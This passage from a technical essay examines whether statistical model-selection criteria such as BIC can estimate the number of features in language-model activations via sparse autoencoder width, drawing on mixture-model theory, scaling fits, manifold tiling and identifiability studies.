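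When the noise variance s2 is fixed and the penalty covers only the decoder entries, replacing the sample size n with the effective sample size n_eff has almost the same effect as multiplying s2 by n/n_eff. Errors in the assumed noise level and in the assumption of independent samples can therefore cancel or compound, and it is impossible to tell which happened from the selected width alone.

### The residual as a tolerance

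A defender of the criteria can accept all of this and give up the claim that e is noise. If we multiply the fixed-variance criterion by s2, it becomes

total squared residual + s2 × penalty

and s2 is now a price. It states how much squared error an additional unit of complexity has to remove, much like the quality setting when someone compresses a photograph. Ramírez and Sapiro took this view of probability models in general when they described them as tools for building a code. Deng and colleagues use an even weaker model for activations, a sparse combination of feature directions plus an error that only has to be small. They found that language-model activations fit this description much better than Gaussian data do.

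If s2 is a tolerance, it doesn't have to match any physical noise, so the objection from determinism no longer applies. A predictable residual or correlated tokens then mean only that a better code exists. One can still compare dictionaries fairly as long as s2 is the same for all of them, and one can choose its value to suit the purpose.

However, the selected width no longer estimates a number of features. In the example with four widths, 200 and 1,600 latents are both correct, for different tolerances. BIC's consistency no longer helps because there is no true number to find.

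A dictionary within the tolerance may also lack the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for four types of autoencoder trained on artificial data with 3,200 known features. According to Shi and colleagues, the data had 100 dimensions and the dictionaries had the correct width. One type, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance, yet only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Plain TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible, but one could hardly tell from BatchTopK's reconstruction error that it had failed.

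Limiting squared error also doesn't reliably limit the effect on a language model's behaviour. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that the effect of an error on the model's output can vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the error's direction. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split the vector for a concept into a small part, built from directions with a strong influence on the output, and a remainder. The small part typically held 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A dictionary allowed to miss 10% of the variance could therefore lose the small part entirely.

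One could instead define the tolerance by changes in the model's predictions, but this may give a very different number of latents. In another study in the survey, the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's predictions used two.

A true feature count could still show up as a range of assumed noise variances s2 that all give the same width. For the three rays in a plane, with active values of 1, a true noise variance of 0.01 and 1,000 points, the extended BIC selects three latents for any s2 between about 0.005 and 0.3. Below that range it begins to split the rays, and above it, it drops real features because the penalty for keeping them outweighs the improvement in fit. The made-up residuals in the table have no such plateau, since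 the selected width doubles each time s2 falls by a factor of three or four. Repeating the selection over a wide range of s2 would show which pattern real activations follow, without requiring the true noise variance.

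## Does the selected number settle as more activations are used?

If activation vectors come from a fixed number of features, collecting more vectors should make the estimate of N more precise without pushing it upwards. BIC and the MAP order rule behave this way when the model is correct, but if it is wrong, the selected number can keep growing as more data are added, so it depends on sample size as well as on the network. Statisticians have studied this most closely for mixture models, which are related to sparse dictionaries but simpler.

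### A theorem about mixtures

In a mixture model, each observation comes from exactly one of m components. Its density is

p(y) = w₁ψ(y | θ₁) + … + w_m ψ(y | θ_m)

where the weights w add up to 1 and ψ is a chosen family of shapes, such as Gaussians with unknown means and covariances. A Bayesian who doesn't know m gives every positive whole number some prior probability. If the family of shapes is right, the posterior concentrates on the true m as n grows.

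Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved that if the assumed component shapes are even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number of components m tends to zero as the data grow. The posterior therefore shifts to ever larger numbers rather than settling on one that is somewhat too high.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from a distribution f₀ that no finite mixture of the chosen family matches exactly. Finite mixtures must still be able to come as close to f₀ as one likes, and the prior must give some probability to these close approximations. The family itself has to meet three conditions:

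- Similar parameters give similar shapes.
- Different sets of components and weights give different densities.
- A component whose parameters run off to an extreme becomes either infinitely flat or infinitely narrow.

Gaussians with unknown means and covariances meet all three.

A classical theorem by Schwartz implies that the posterior concentrates on densities arbitrarily close to f₀. We then need to show that, for any fixed m, mixtures with at most m components can't get arbitrarily close to f₀. Suppose a sequence of them approached f₀. If their parameters stay bounded, a subsequence converges to a mixture with at most m components. That mixture would equal f₀, which contradicts the assumption that no finite mixture does. If instead the parameters of a component with non-vanishing weight become extreme without limit, that component becomes infinitely flat or narrow, and the sequence can't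 approach f₀. So some region around f₀ contains no mixture with m or fewer components, and the posterior concentrates inside that region.

Miller and Harrison had already warned in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (2015) that the posterior would probably diverge in this situation, but they gave no proof.

The theorem doesn't establish how quickly the number grows, but a rough calculation with BIC illustrates the effect of sample size. Suppose two Gaussian components fit the data almost perfectly, but the true shapes are slightly different from Gaussian, and a third component lowers the misfit by 0.001 per observation. A component on the real line has three parameters (a mean, a variance and a weight), so adding one increases the BIC penalty by 3 ln n. The total improvement in fit, 0.001n, exceeds this penalty once n passes about 31,000. BIC would therefore usually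 select the correct two components from 10,000 observations, but too many from 100,000.

### The growth in practice

Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to samples of 50 to 10,000 points. The posterior concentrated on the right number of components when the data came from one or two Gaussians. When the data came from Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the number kept rising as the sample grew. It also rose when 99% of the points came from two Gaussians and 1% from a Laplace distribution.

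The same happened with measurements of gene activity in 3,008 cells from mouse brains. With 100 cells, the posterior matched the known number of cell types. With more cells, it shifted to larger and larger numbers. At each large sample size, it was concentrated on a narrow range, so a researcher with only one data set would have seen a precise estimate and no sign that it depended on the number of cells.

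Cai and colleagues show that if the number of components is capped to prevent this, the posterior typically concentrates at the cap. With data from two Laplace components and a prior that allowed one to six, it concentrated on six. Similarly, if a criterion selects the widest of five sparse autoencoders, the result may reflect only the largest width tested.

How much this matters at ordinary sample sizes depends on how wrong the assumed component shapes are. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, returned to the mouse cells, using the ten most variable genes and taking the seven known cell types as the truth. The most probable number of components was eight when the model allowed genes to be correlated within each Gaussian component, and 16 when it assumed they were uncorrelated.

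The eight components mostly did not match the seven cell types, even though their number was nearly right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the clusters agreed with the cell types at about 0.38, compared with about 0.34 for the cruder model.

*Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) offers a possible remedy for mixtures by letting each component deviate from its assumed shape by a set amount. Earlier robust methods allowed a deviation in the overall density, which doesn't guarantee a meaningful number of components. The new method finds the correct number in large data sets under what the paper calls natural conditions. To adapt it to dictionaries, we would need to know how much the direction of a single feature can vary between inputs, and we don't know this for language models.

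### When the criterion has no minimum

For some data sets, AIC and BIC don't select any size within the range tried. In *Mixture of von Mises-Fisher distribution with sparse prototypes*, Rossi and Barbaro (2022) clustered 475 abstracts of computer science reports using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Their model groups texts by direction, so it is closer to a sparse autoencoder's dictionary than a Gaussian mixture is. The abstracts came from four research areas, but AIC and BIC kept falling as components were added.

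The data set also has fewer texts than words, which may be a second cause alongside wrong component shapes. BIC recovered the true number of components on simulated data with more observations (1,000) than dimensions (100). For the abstracts, Rossi and Barbaro recommend stronger penalties, such as 2 ln 1,000 = 13.8 per parameter instead of BIC's ln 475 = 6.2.

A stronger penalty can settle on a number, but other methods may select a different one. For 672 regulatory filings by the bank Wells Fargo, the same kind of model with a stronger penalty selected 14 clusters, a more restricted model with AIC selected three, and a standard clustering method with its own index selected two. Rossi and Barbaro conclude that such criteria should guide exploration and can't prove that a specific number of clusters exists.

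### From mixtures to dictionaries

The theorem by Cai and colleagues covers mixtures, not sparse dictionaries. In a dictionary, an activation vector is a sum of k columns, each multiplied by its own value, so it doesn't belong to a single component. A dictionary with k = 1 is close to a mixture, with one ray-shaped component for each column. For larger k, every set of k columns acts as a component, and these components share their parameters. We can't assume the theorem's conditions hold in that case, least of all the condition that different parameters give different densities.

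The mechanism behind the theorem is more general, though. If no finite model matches the distribution exactly but larger models keep getting closer to it, each enlargement improves the fit by an amount proportional to n, while a penalty on the parameters grows only as ln n. The residuals of sparse autoencoders contain structure, which suggests that these models are inexact.

With many activation vectors, BIC favors adding a column to the dictionary even if it reduces the error very little. If the column reduces the squared error by a small fraction δ, the misfit falls by about ndδ, while the penalty increases by about d ln n for the column's d entries. BIC therefore favors adding the column when δ exceeds (ln n)/n, which is about two parts in 100 million for a billion activation vectors. Whether the selected width settles depends on how quickly the error falls as the dictionary gets wider.

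### How the error falls with width

Gao and colleagues measured this on GPT-4 in 2024. They trained TopK autoencoders of many widths until the error stopped improving, and fitted the curve

error = A·N^(−g) + B

The error is measured as a fraction of the error from always predicting the mean activation. The constant A, the exponent g and the floor B all depend on k. The exponent is 0.017 + 0.042 ln k. For k = 32, the exponent is 0.16 and the floor is about 0.20, so according to the fitted curve, going from one million latents to 16 million lowers the error from about 0.36 to 0.30.

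The floor is the error that would remain at infinite width. Gao and colleagues initially saw no clear reason to expect one, but including it substantially improved the fits. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that the autoencoder can't represent efficiently. They also found that autoencoders trained on larger language models need more latents to reach the same error, and that their error falls more slowly with width.

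These fits came from a single layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted a separate curve to each of the 68 layers in two Gemma 2 models, using 844 public autoencoders. The exponent varied between layers, so no single value of g can be used for all of them. Measures of the geometry of the activations predicted the exponent better than layer depth did. The floor is even less certain, because most layers had autoencoders of only two widths in common, which isn't enough to separate a floor from a slow decline. Zaher and colleagues could therefore estimate it at only six layers per model.

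### What BIC and AIC would select

The following calculation is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that the mean squared residual s2 falls as N^(−g) with no floor, k is fixed, and the penalty covers only the decoder entries. Up to a constant, BIC is then

−g·n·d ln N + N·d ln n

The first term falls as the dictionary widens, and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

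N = g·n / ln n

AIC charges 2 per entry instead of ln n, so it selects N = g·n/2. The dimension d cancels in both cases.

If the error has a floor, the selected width is multiplied by the share of the error above that floor. The last column of the table assumes that the floor makes up half of the error at one million latents.

| Activation vectors n | AIC, g = 0.1 | BIC, g = 0.1 | BIC with a floor |
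|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5 million | 0.54 million | 0.29 million |
| 1 billion | 50 million | 4.8 million | 2.3 million |
| 10 billion | 500 million | 43 million | 19 million |

Without an error floor, BIC selects about nine times as many latents when given ten times as much data. A floor slows this growth but does not stop it. Once the floor makes up most of the error, the selected width grows as (n/ln n)^(1/(1 + g)). For g = 0.1, ten times as much data then gives about 7.4 times as many latents.

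We can also repeat the calculation with the fitted curve for GPT-4, including its floor. Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. For that many tokens and k = 32, BIC with a decoder-only penalty would select about 75 million latents. With ten times as many tokens, it would select about 540 million. Both numbers are far above the widths used to fit the curve, so they mainly show that BIC would have selected a width larger than any of those.

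The calculation treats all tokens as independent. If a billion tokens carry only as much information as ten million independent ones, and we use ten million throughout, BIC without a floor selects about 62,000 latents instead of 4.8 million. The selected number still grows as more text is added.

### The cost of naming the active latents

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of naming the active latents, which is about 2nk ln N on the scale of the misfit. This cost grows in proportion to n, just as the improvement in fit does, so more data no longer automatically favours a wider dictionary. The criterion becomes

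−n(dg − 2k) ln N + N·d ln n

If dg is larger than 2k, the best width is N = (g − 2k/d)·n/ln n, which still grows with n. If dg is smaller than 2k, both terms rise with N, so the smallest dictionary is always selected. For d = 768, the size of an activation vector in GPT-2 small, and g = 0.1, the threshold is k = 38.4.

| Active latents k | Selected N, 1 billion vectors | Selected N, 10 billion vectors |
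|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.8 million | 25 million |
| 32 | 0.80 million | 7.2 million |
| 38 | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| 39 | smallest offered | smallest offered |

The last two rows are for the same network. In the last row, the person training the autoencoder allowed one more active latent per input, and the selected width dropped from hundreds of thousands to the minimum.

In reality, g also changes with k. If we use the exponent that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, the switch for d = 768 moves to about k = 76. That exponent comes from a much larger model, so the exact position means little, but the switch is still sharp.

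The selected width does settle when the naming cost is combined with an error floor. As the dictionary widens, the floor makes up a growing share of the error, so each doubling of the width removes a smaller fraction of the total error. The cost of naming the latents rises by the same amount with every doubling. At some width the benefit of reducing the error equals the added naming cost, and more data won't move the selected width past that point.

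A selected width that stops growing with n is not enough to show that the criterion has counted features. The width levels off here even though the calculation contains no list of features, only a smooth curve with a floor. With d = 768, g = 0.1 and the floor from the earlier example, it approaches 29 million latents if k is 16 and 430,000 if k is 20. A real count should also stay roughly the same when k changes a little. In some of Dumitrescu and Giurcăneanu's simulations, for example, the criterion chose the wrong k and still came within one atom of the true dictionary size.

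### New features or finer pieces of old ones

So far we have treated growth in the selected width as a sign of a wrong model, but it could also have a harmless explanation. If a network has very many features and most are rare, more data will reveal more of them, and the selected width should grow. To distinguish between these explanations, we need to know what the additional latents do.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turned this into a problem of dividing a budget. In their model, an activation vector is a sum of features, and feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of the inputs. Each feature has its own subspace, which may have more than one dimension. An autoencoder with N latents assigns Nᵢ of them to feature i, and its total loss is

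p₁L₁(N₁) + p₂L₂(N₂) + …

where Lᵢ(Nᵢ) is the average loss on feature i, including the sparsity penalty, when Nᵢ latents represent it. Training is assumed to find the assignment with the lowest total. This simple sum requires every latent to serve only one feature and the subspaces to be perpendicular. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real autoencoders violate both conditions.

Suppose first that every feature is a single direction that is either on or off. One latent is enough for each feature, so the best autoencoder with N latents gives one to each of the N most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+a)), the part of the loss that more latents can remove falls as N^(−a). This reproduces the observed power law, and every additional latent represents a new feature.

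The answer changes if some features are manifolds, whose values lie on a curve or curved surface, such as a circle or a sphere. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle. Four latents were enough to cover it, but adding dozens more kept lowering the loss slightly, because each could specialise in a shorter arc. They call this tiling. A common manifold can therefore use up latents that would otherwise have represented rare features.

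To see when this happens, assume that the loss on every feature falls as Nᵢ^(−b). In the best assignment, moving one latent from any feature to another brings no gain, which makes Nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+b)). The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If b is larger than a, the benefit of tiling runs out quickly. The number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N.
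- If b is smaller than a, tiling keeps paying off. The most common manifolds take a fixed share of all latents, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times wider finds only 5.4 times as many features. As the dictionary widens, the share of latents that correspond to separate features tends to zero.

A single manifold can take up most of an autoencoder's latents. In a numerical simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold and all others single directions, with a = 0.5. When b was much smaller than a, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the manifold. If BIC selected this width, reading it as the number of features would give more than thirty times the number the autoencoder had learned.

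Which case applies can't be determined from the scaling curve, because in this model the loss falls with the smaller of the two exponents. A measured g of 0.1 could mean that feature frequencies fall off slowly, in which case the growth in the BIC calculation would come from finding more real features. It could also mean that tiling brings slow gains, and then most of that growth would be an artefact.

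### Do real autoencoders tile?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because they don't know how feature frequencies fall off or what shape real manifolds have. Their main reason for doubt is an experiment on artificial spheres. On a hollow sphere, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss could keep falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, b was about 0.05. But when the distance varied, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis.

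Varying distance is probably the more realistic case, since it corresponds to a feature whose strength varies. An earlier study that Michaud co-wrote found such variation in language models. If this variation is typical, b is effectively infinite and tiling stops early.

They also checked whether latents tile small manifolds, in which case neighbouring latents should point in nearly the same direction. In Gemma Scope autoencoders for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had an extremely similar neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the dictionary they examined more closely, the neighbour of each such latent was dead, so these pairs weren't tiling a manifold. An autoencoder for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close neighbours, but those could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little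 to discourage.

The feature frequencies measured so far don't support the view that tiling dominates. In two Gemma Scope autoencoders, the firing frequency of latents fell with their rank, with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 between ranks 100 and 10,000. Michaud and colleagues take this to suggest that a lies between about 0.5 and 0.7, which would easily allow b to be smaller. But their model defines the slope as −(1 + a), so these measurements would put a below zero, and b could not be smaller than a. This doesn't rule out tiling, because the slope may be steeper among rarer latents, and latents may not match features one to one.

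Newer work shows that some tiling occurs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along such a curve changed the model's output smoothly, so the model appears to use the curves. An autoencoder could represent a curve with a small group of latents that are all active together and span the whole curve, or it could tile the curve, with different latents for different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, in which many redundant latents respond to overlapping parts of a curve.

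The number of latents one feature occupies also depends on a training choice, the number of active latents k. In the simulation with known manifolds in 128 dimensions and a dictionary of 512 latents, compact groups were most common near k = 4. With fewer active latents, the manifolds broke up across unrelated latents, and with more, redundant latents became active together.

The layer-by-layer fits by Zaher and colleagues also suggest curved structure. They trained autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds and found that a manifold's number of dimensions determined how quickly the error fell with width, while its curvature determined how much error was left at the largest width. In the Gemma models, the exponents and the few floors they could estimate followed the predicted order. We would expect this if autoencoders use latents to approximate curved surfaces, but it isn't conclusive, because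 a layer where more separate features are active at once could also appear to have more dimensions.

Converting a selected width into a number of features would require knowing what share of a large dictionary's latents goes to tiling, which none of these studies measures. The conversion would be necessary even if tiling stops early, because a feature with three dimensions still took about six latents in the experiments where the loss levelled off. The number of useful latents would therefore exceed the number of features by a factor that depends on the features' dimensions.

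## Are the learned features identifiable enough to be counted?

Counting features by counting latents makes sense only if the data determine the latents. In the model x = Df + e, the data might determine the number of columns N in D, the directions of those columns, or the feature values f, also called codes. The data can determine one of these without determining the others. The BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 3,200 known features had the right width, but it found only three of the directions.

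The three rays in a plane were easy to count only because each input had one active feature. If two features are active on every input, with freely varying positive values, the points fill the plane. Two active latents per point can then reconstruct everything exactly even if we rotate all three directions by 20°, or replace them with four directions spaced 90° apart. The density of the points might still help identify the true directions, but reconstruction error and sparsity no longer do.

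### When a sparse code is unique

Classical theory starts with a known dictionary and asks when each x has only one sparse code. One answer uses the coherence, the largest overlap between two columns of length 1:

μ = max |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩| over all i ≠ j

Suppose a code with k active latents exactly reproduces an activation x. If k is below ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the dictionary's coherence (the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions), no other code with at most k active latents reproduces x. This bound is very conservative. A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.11, so the bound guarantees uniqueness only up to about five active latents, whereas sparse autoencoders typically use dozens or hundreds.

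The restricted isometry property covers much larger k. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every vector z with at most 2k non-zero entries and some δ below 1. Suppose two codes with k active latents each produce the same x. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and D maps it to zero. The left-hand inequality then forces the difference itself to be zero, so the codes are identical. Random dictionaries have this property for k up to the order of d/ln(N/k). For a trained dictionary it is impossible to check directly. With 4,096 latents and k = 40, there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns.

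When the dictionary is also unknown, features have to occur in varied combinations to be identifiable. If two features always appear together in the same proportion, the data contain only the sum of their directions, and one dictionary column fits as well as two. If they still appear together but their proportions vary, the data determine the plane the two directions span, but not the directions themselves.

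### A theorem for an unknown number of features

Most classical results on dictionary learning take N as given, but *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves one that does not. It assumes that every activation vector is exactly a sum of feature directions with non-negative values, and compares all dictionaries, of any width, that reproduce the data. A dictionary is identifiable if the columns of every other such dictionary fall into separate groups, one per feature, and a positive combination of each group points almost exactly along that feature. The other dictionaries can therefore have more columns, because they split features, but never fewer, so the identifiable dictionary has the minimum width, which is the number we want.

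Such a dictionary exists if the data meet four conditions:

- **Sparsity.** The number of features active on one input stays below a constant, however many features there are.
- **Non-degeneracy.** When a feature is active, its average value does not shrink towards zero as the number of features grows.
- **Low co-occurrence.** Among the inputs that contain feature i, the share that also contain feature j is far below 1/√N, for every pair.
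- **Low coherence.** The cosine similarity between any two directions tends to zero.

Sparsity and non-degeneracy are plausible for language, but low co-occurrence is not. With a million features, 1/√N is 0.1%, so fewer than one in a thousand passages about the Golden Gate Bridge could also involve San Francisco. A feature for lions could almost never appear with the feature for animals. Even unrelated features would break this condition if one of them were present in more than 0.1% of all text, because it would accompany the others at that rate by chance. In a simulation with 256 features, Chen and colleagues saw their training method's recovery rate drop sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or 6%.

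The features may still be identifiable when a sufficient condition fails. But the theorem leaves out part of the problem, because it only considers alternative dictionaries that meet the same four conditions. A dictionary that replaces one column with two nearly parallel ones, and uses each on half of the inputs, is excluded because its coherence is close to 1. This kind of splitting makes latents hard to count. The theorem is also hard to apply because it assumes exact reconstruction, and the autoencoders leave much of real activation vectors unexplained.

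An autoencoder can fail to recover features even when they are identifiable. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed the reconstruction loss of an autoencoder whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. In one example, three features point in directions 120° apart and are all active, with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An optimal autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, because each feature partly cancels the others. The autoencoder does recover the features when they are so sparse that practically every input contains at most one. In that limit, the optimum is unique if the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are true features. For wider autoencoders, Cui and colleagues proved only that the true directions plus some unused latents are among the optima. Splitting a latent into two identical halves gives the same loss, so the number of true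 features cannot be inferred from the optimum.

### Stable directions with unstable codes

Nobody can directly check whether an autoencoder has recovered a language model's true features, because no list of them exists. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define identifiability as agreement between training runs. It requires that two autoencoders of the same design, trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, end up with nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. Two runs that disagree can't both have found the true features, though two that agree may both be wrong in the same way.

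Their impossibility theorem shows that a stable dictionary isn't enough. Take four columns in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5

The point (3, 3) equals both 3d₁ + 3d₂ and √5·d₃ + √5·d₄. Both codes are exact and use two latents, but they share none. Two training runs could therefore learn the same four columns and still give this input different interpretations. The general proof uses a similar construction in k dimensions to show that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that trained autoencoders learn them.

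Nelson and colleagues then relax the restricted isometry property so that it applies to actual data. It has to hold only for the latents active on either of two randomly drawn inputs, rather than for every possible set of columns. Latents must also occur in varied combinations and with sufficiently varied values. Under these conditions, two autoencoders with low reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionary and codes, and the differences vanish as the error goes to zero. While checking the proof with the Lean proof assistant, the team found that the original assumption about varied values was too weak and replaced it.

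Both autoencoders in this theorem have the same width, so the theorem does not identify N. It could hold separately at 4,000 and at 8,000 latents, with a different dictionary at each width.

To test the theory, the team trained four types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents and k = 40. AbsTopK keeps the values with the largest magnitude, including negative ones. iSAE adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the relaxed property. The multistep version also refines each code in five steps. Code overlap is the number of latents that two runs both activate on an input, divided by the number that either activates, after matching the two dictionaries.

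| Type | Simulated: error | Simulated: code overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: code overlap | Pythia-160M: mean cosine of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| iSAE, multistep | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On simulated data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the multistep version found essentially the same codes every time. On the language model Pythia-160M, it had the lowest error and the least agreement. Most of the gain there came from allowing negative values, which raised the overlap from roughly 23 of 40 latents to 31. The penalty then reduced the overlap to about 28.

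Allowing negative values also changes what we count. Autoencoders restricted to positive values often learn two latents with opposite directions, which a single signed latent can replace. The simulation used signed values, which put ordinary TopK at a disadvantage.

Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement on real activations to optimisation. They may be right, but then a better encoder should have reduced the disagreement, as it did in the simulation. It is equally possible that real activation vectors have many sparse descriptions of similar quality, and that a more flexible encoder reaches more of them.

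### How much two training runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025) made the first large comparison of training runs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They gave TopK autoencoders the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximise total similarity. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. In 768 dimensions, a similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, but two directions at that threshold are still about 45° apart.

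Two runs of an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. With 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30%. Overlap fell with more latents or a larger k, and rose with longer training. Many of the latents found in only one run still had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next, assuming that all animals are equally easy to catch. Since 42% of a run's 32,768 latents reappear in a second run, the same calculation gives 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 features. But if every latent had a 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be absent from all eight, not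 35%. So some latents reappear almost every time and others almost never. The estimate is too low if the latents seen only once are real features, and too high if they are accidents of training.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency is attainable and that researchers should prioritize it. With suitable design choices, they reached a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This result conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's than it appears to, because the score is the average similarity over matched pairs, whereas Paulo and Belrose count the pairs above a threshold. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though 30% of the latents had no real counterpart.

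*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each latent reappears across training runs. The main experiment used 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. The paper calls a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table shows the shares of stable and unstable latents for each type of autoencoder.

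| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The stable latents aren't just an artefact of the method. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated explanations of the latents could still score well. In the trained model, stable latents also carried most of the information. Removing unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when four times as many were removed because they activate less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

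The unstable directions rarely reappear individually, but together they span much the same subspace in every run. In a simulation, 80 true features had unrelated directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 lay in a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently.

Recovering the subspace is not enough to count the features. In one GPT-2 dictionary, the roughly 1,600 unstable latents occupy an effective 450 to 500 dimensions, but a subspace of that size could contain any number of feature directions. In the simulation, Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of the 20 features by clustering the inputs on which only one unstable latent was active, so at least in that case the data contained more information than the autoencoder used.

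### More data

More training data increases agreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent. These are their results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: latents shared with the reference | L1 penalty: latents shared with the reference |
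|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, when fewer than one in five BatchTopK latents matched. As in the test with 3,200 known features, reconstruction error was a poor guide to the learned directions. Two of the three matched pairs the paper describes have the same position in both dictionaries. This suggests that the runs began from the same random weights, which would make matches more likely than between runs with different seeds.

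Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the one trained on all of it if the training loss approaches its long-run average, the optimiser approaches the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same features. More data helps with the loss, but it can't single out one solution when several with different features are equally good. In experiments on GPT-2, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising slowly.

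### Splitting, absorption and combination

Comparing dictionaries of different widths raises another problem, because wider dictionaries describe the same inputs with different latents. Feature splitting is one example. Bricken and colleagues found a general latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, and in a wider dictionary they found three specific latents instead, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

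In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one's role. Suppose a network adds one direction for "starts with L" and another for "lion" whenever it reads the word "lion". An autoencoder can represent the word with one active latent instead of two by learning a "lion" latent whose direction is the sum of both. The general latent then responds to words that start with L, except "lion". The number of latents stays the same, but if enough specific latents absorb the general feature, no words are left to activate the general latent, and a count would miss a feature that the network uses.

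*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives an example in which two feature counts fit equally well. A network represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes, by adding a colour direction and a shape direction. A dictionary with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, reconstructs every input exactly using two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents, one per combination, does the same with one, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary is therefore favoured if only one latent can be active per input, and the smaller one if the width is limited to six.

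With many inputs, the extended BIC would choose the dictionary with nine latents over the one with six basic features, because recording one value per input adds a smaller penalty than recording two. Variation in strength can distinguish the two dictionaries. If colour and shape vary in intensity independently, blue squares spread over a plane instead of lying along one direction. A single "blue square" latent then leaves an error, and the dictionary with six latents fits better.

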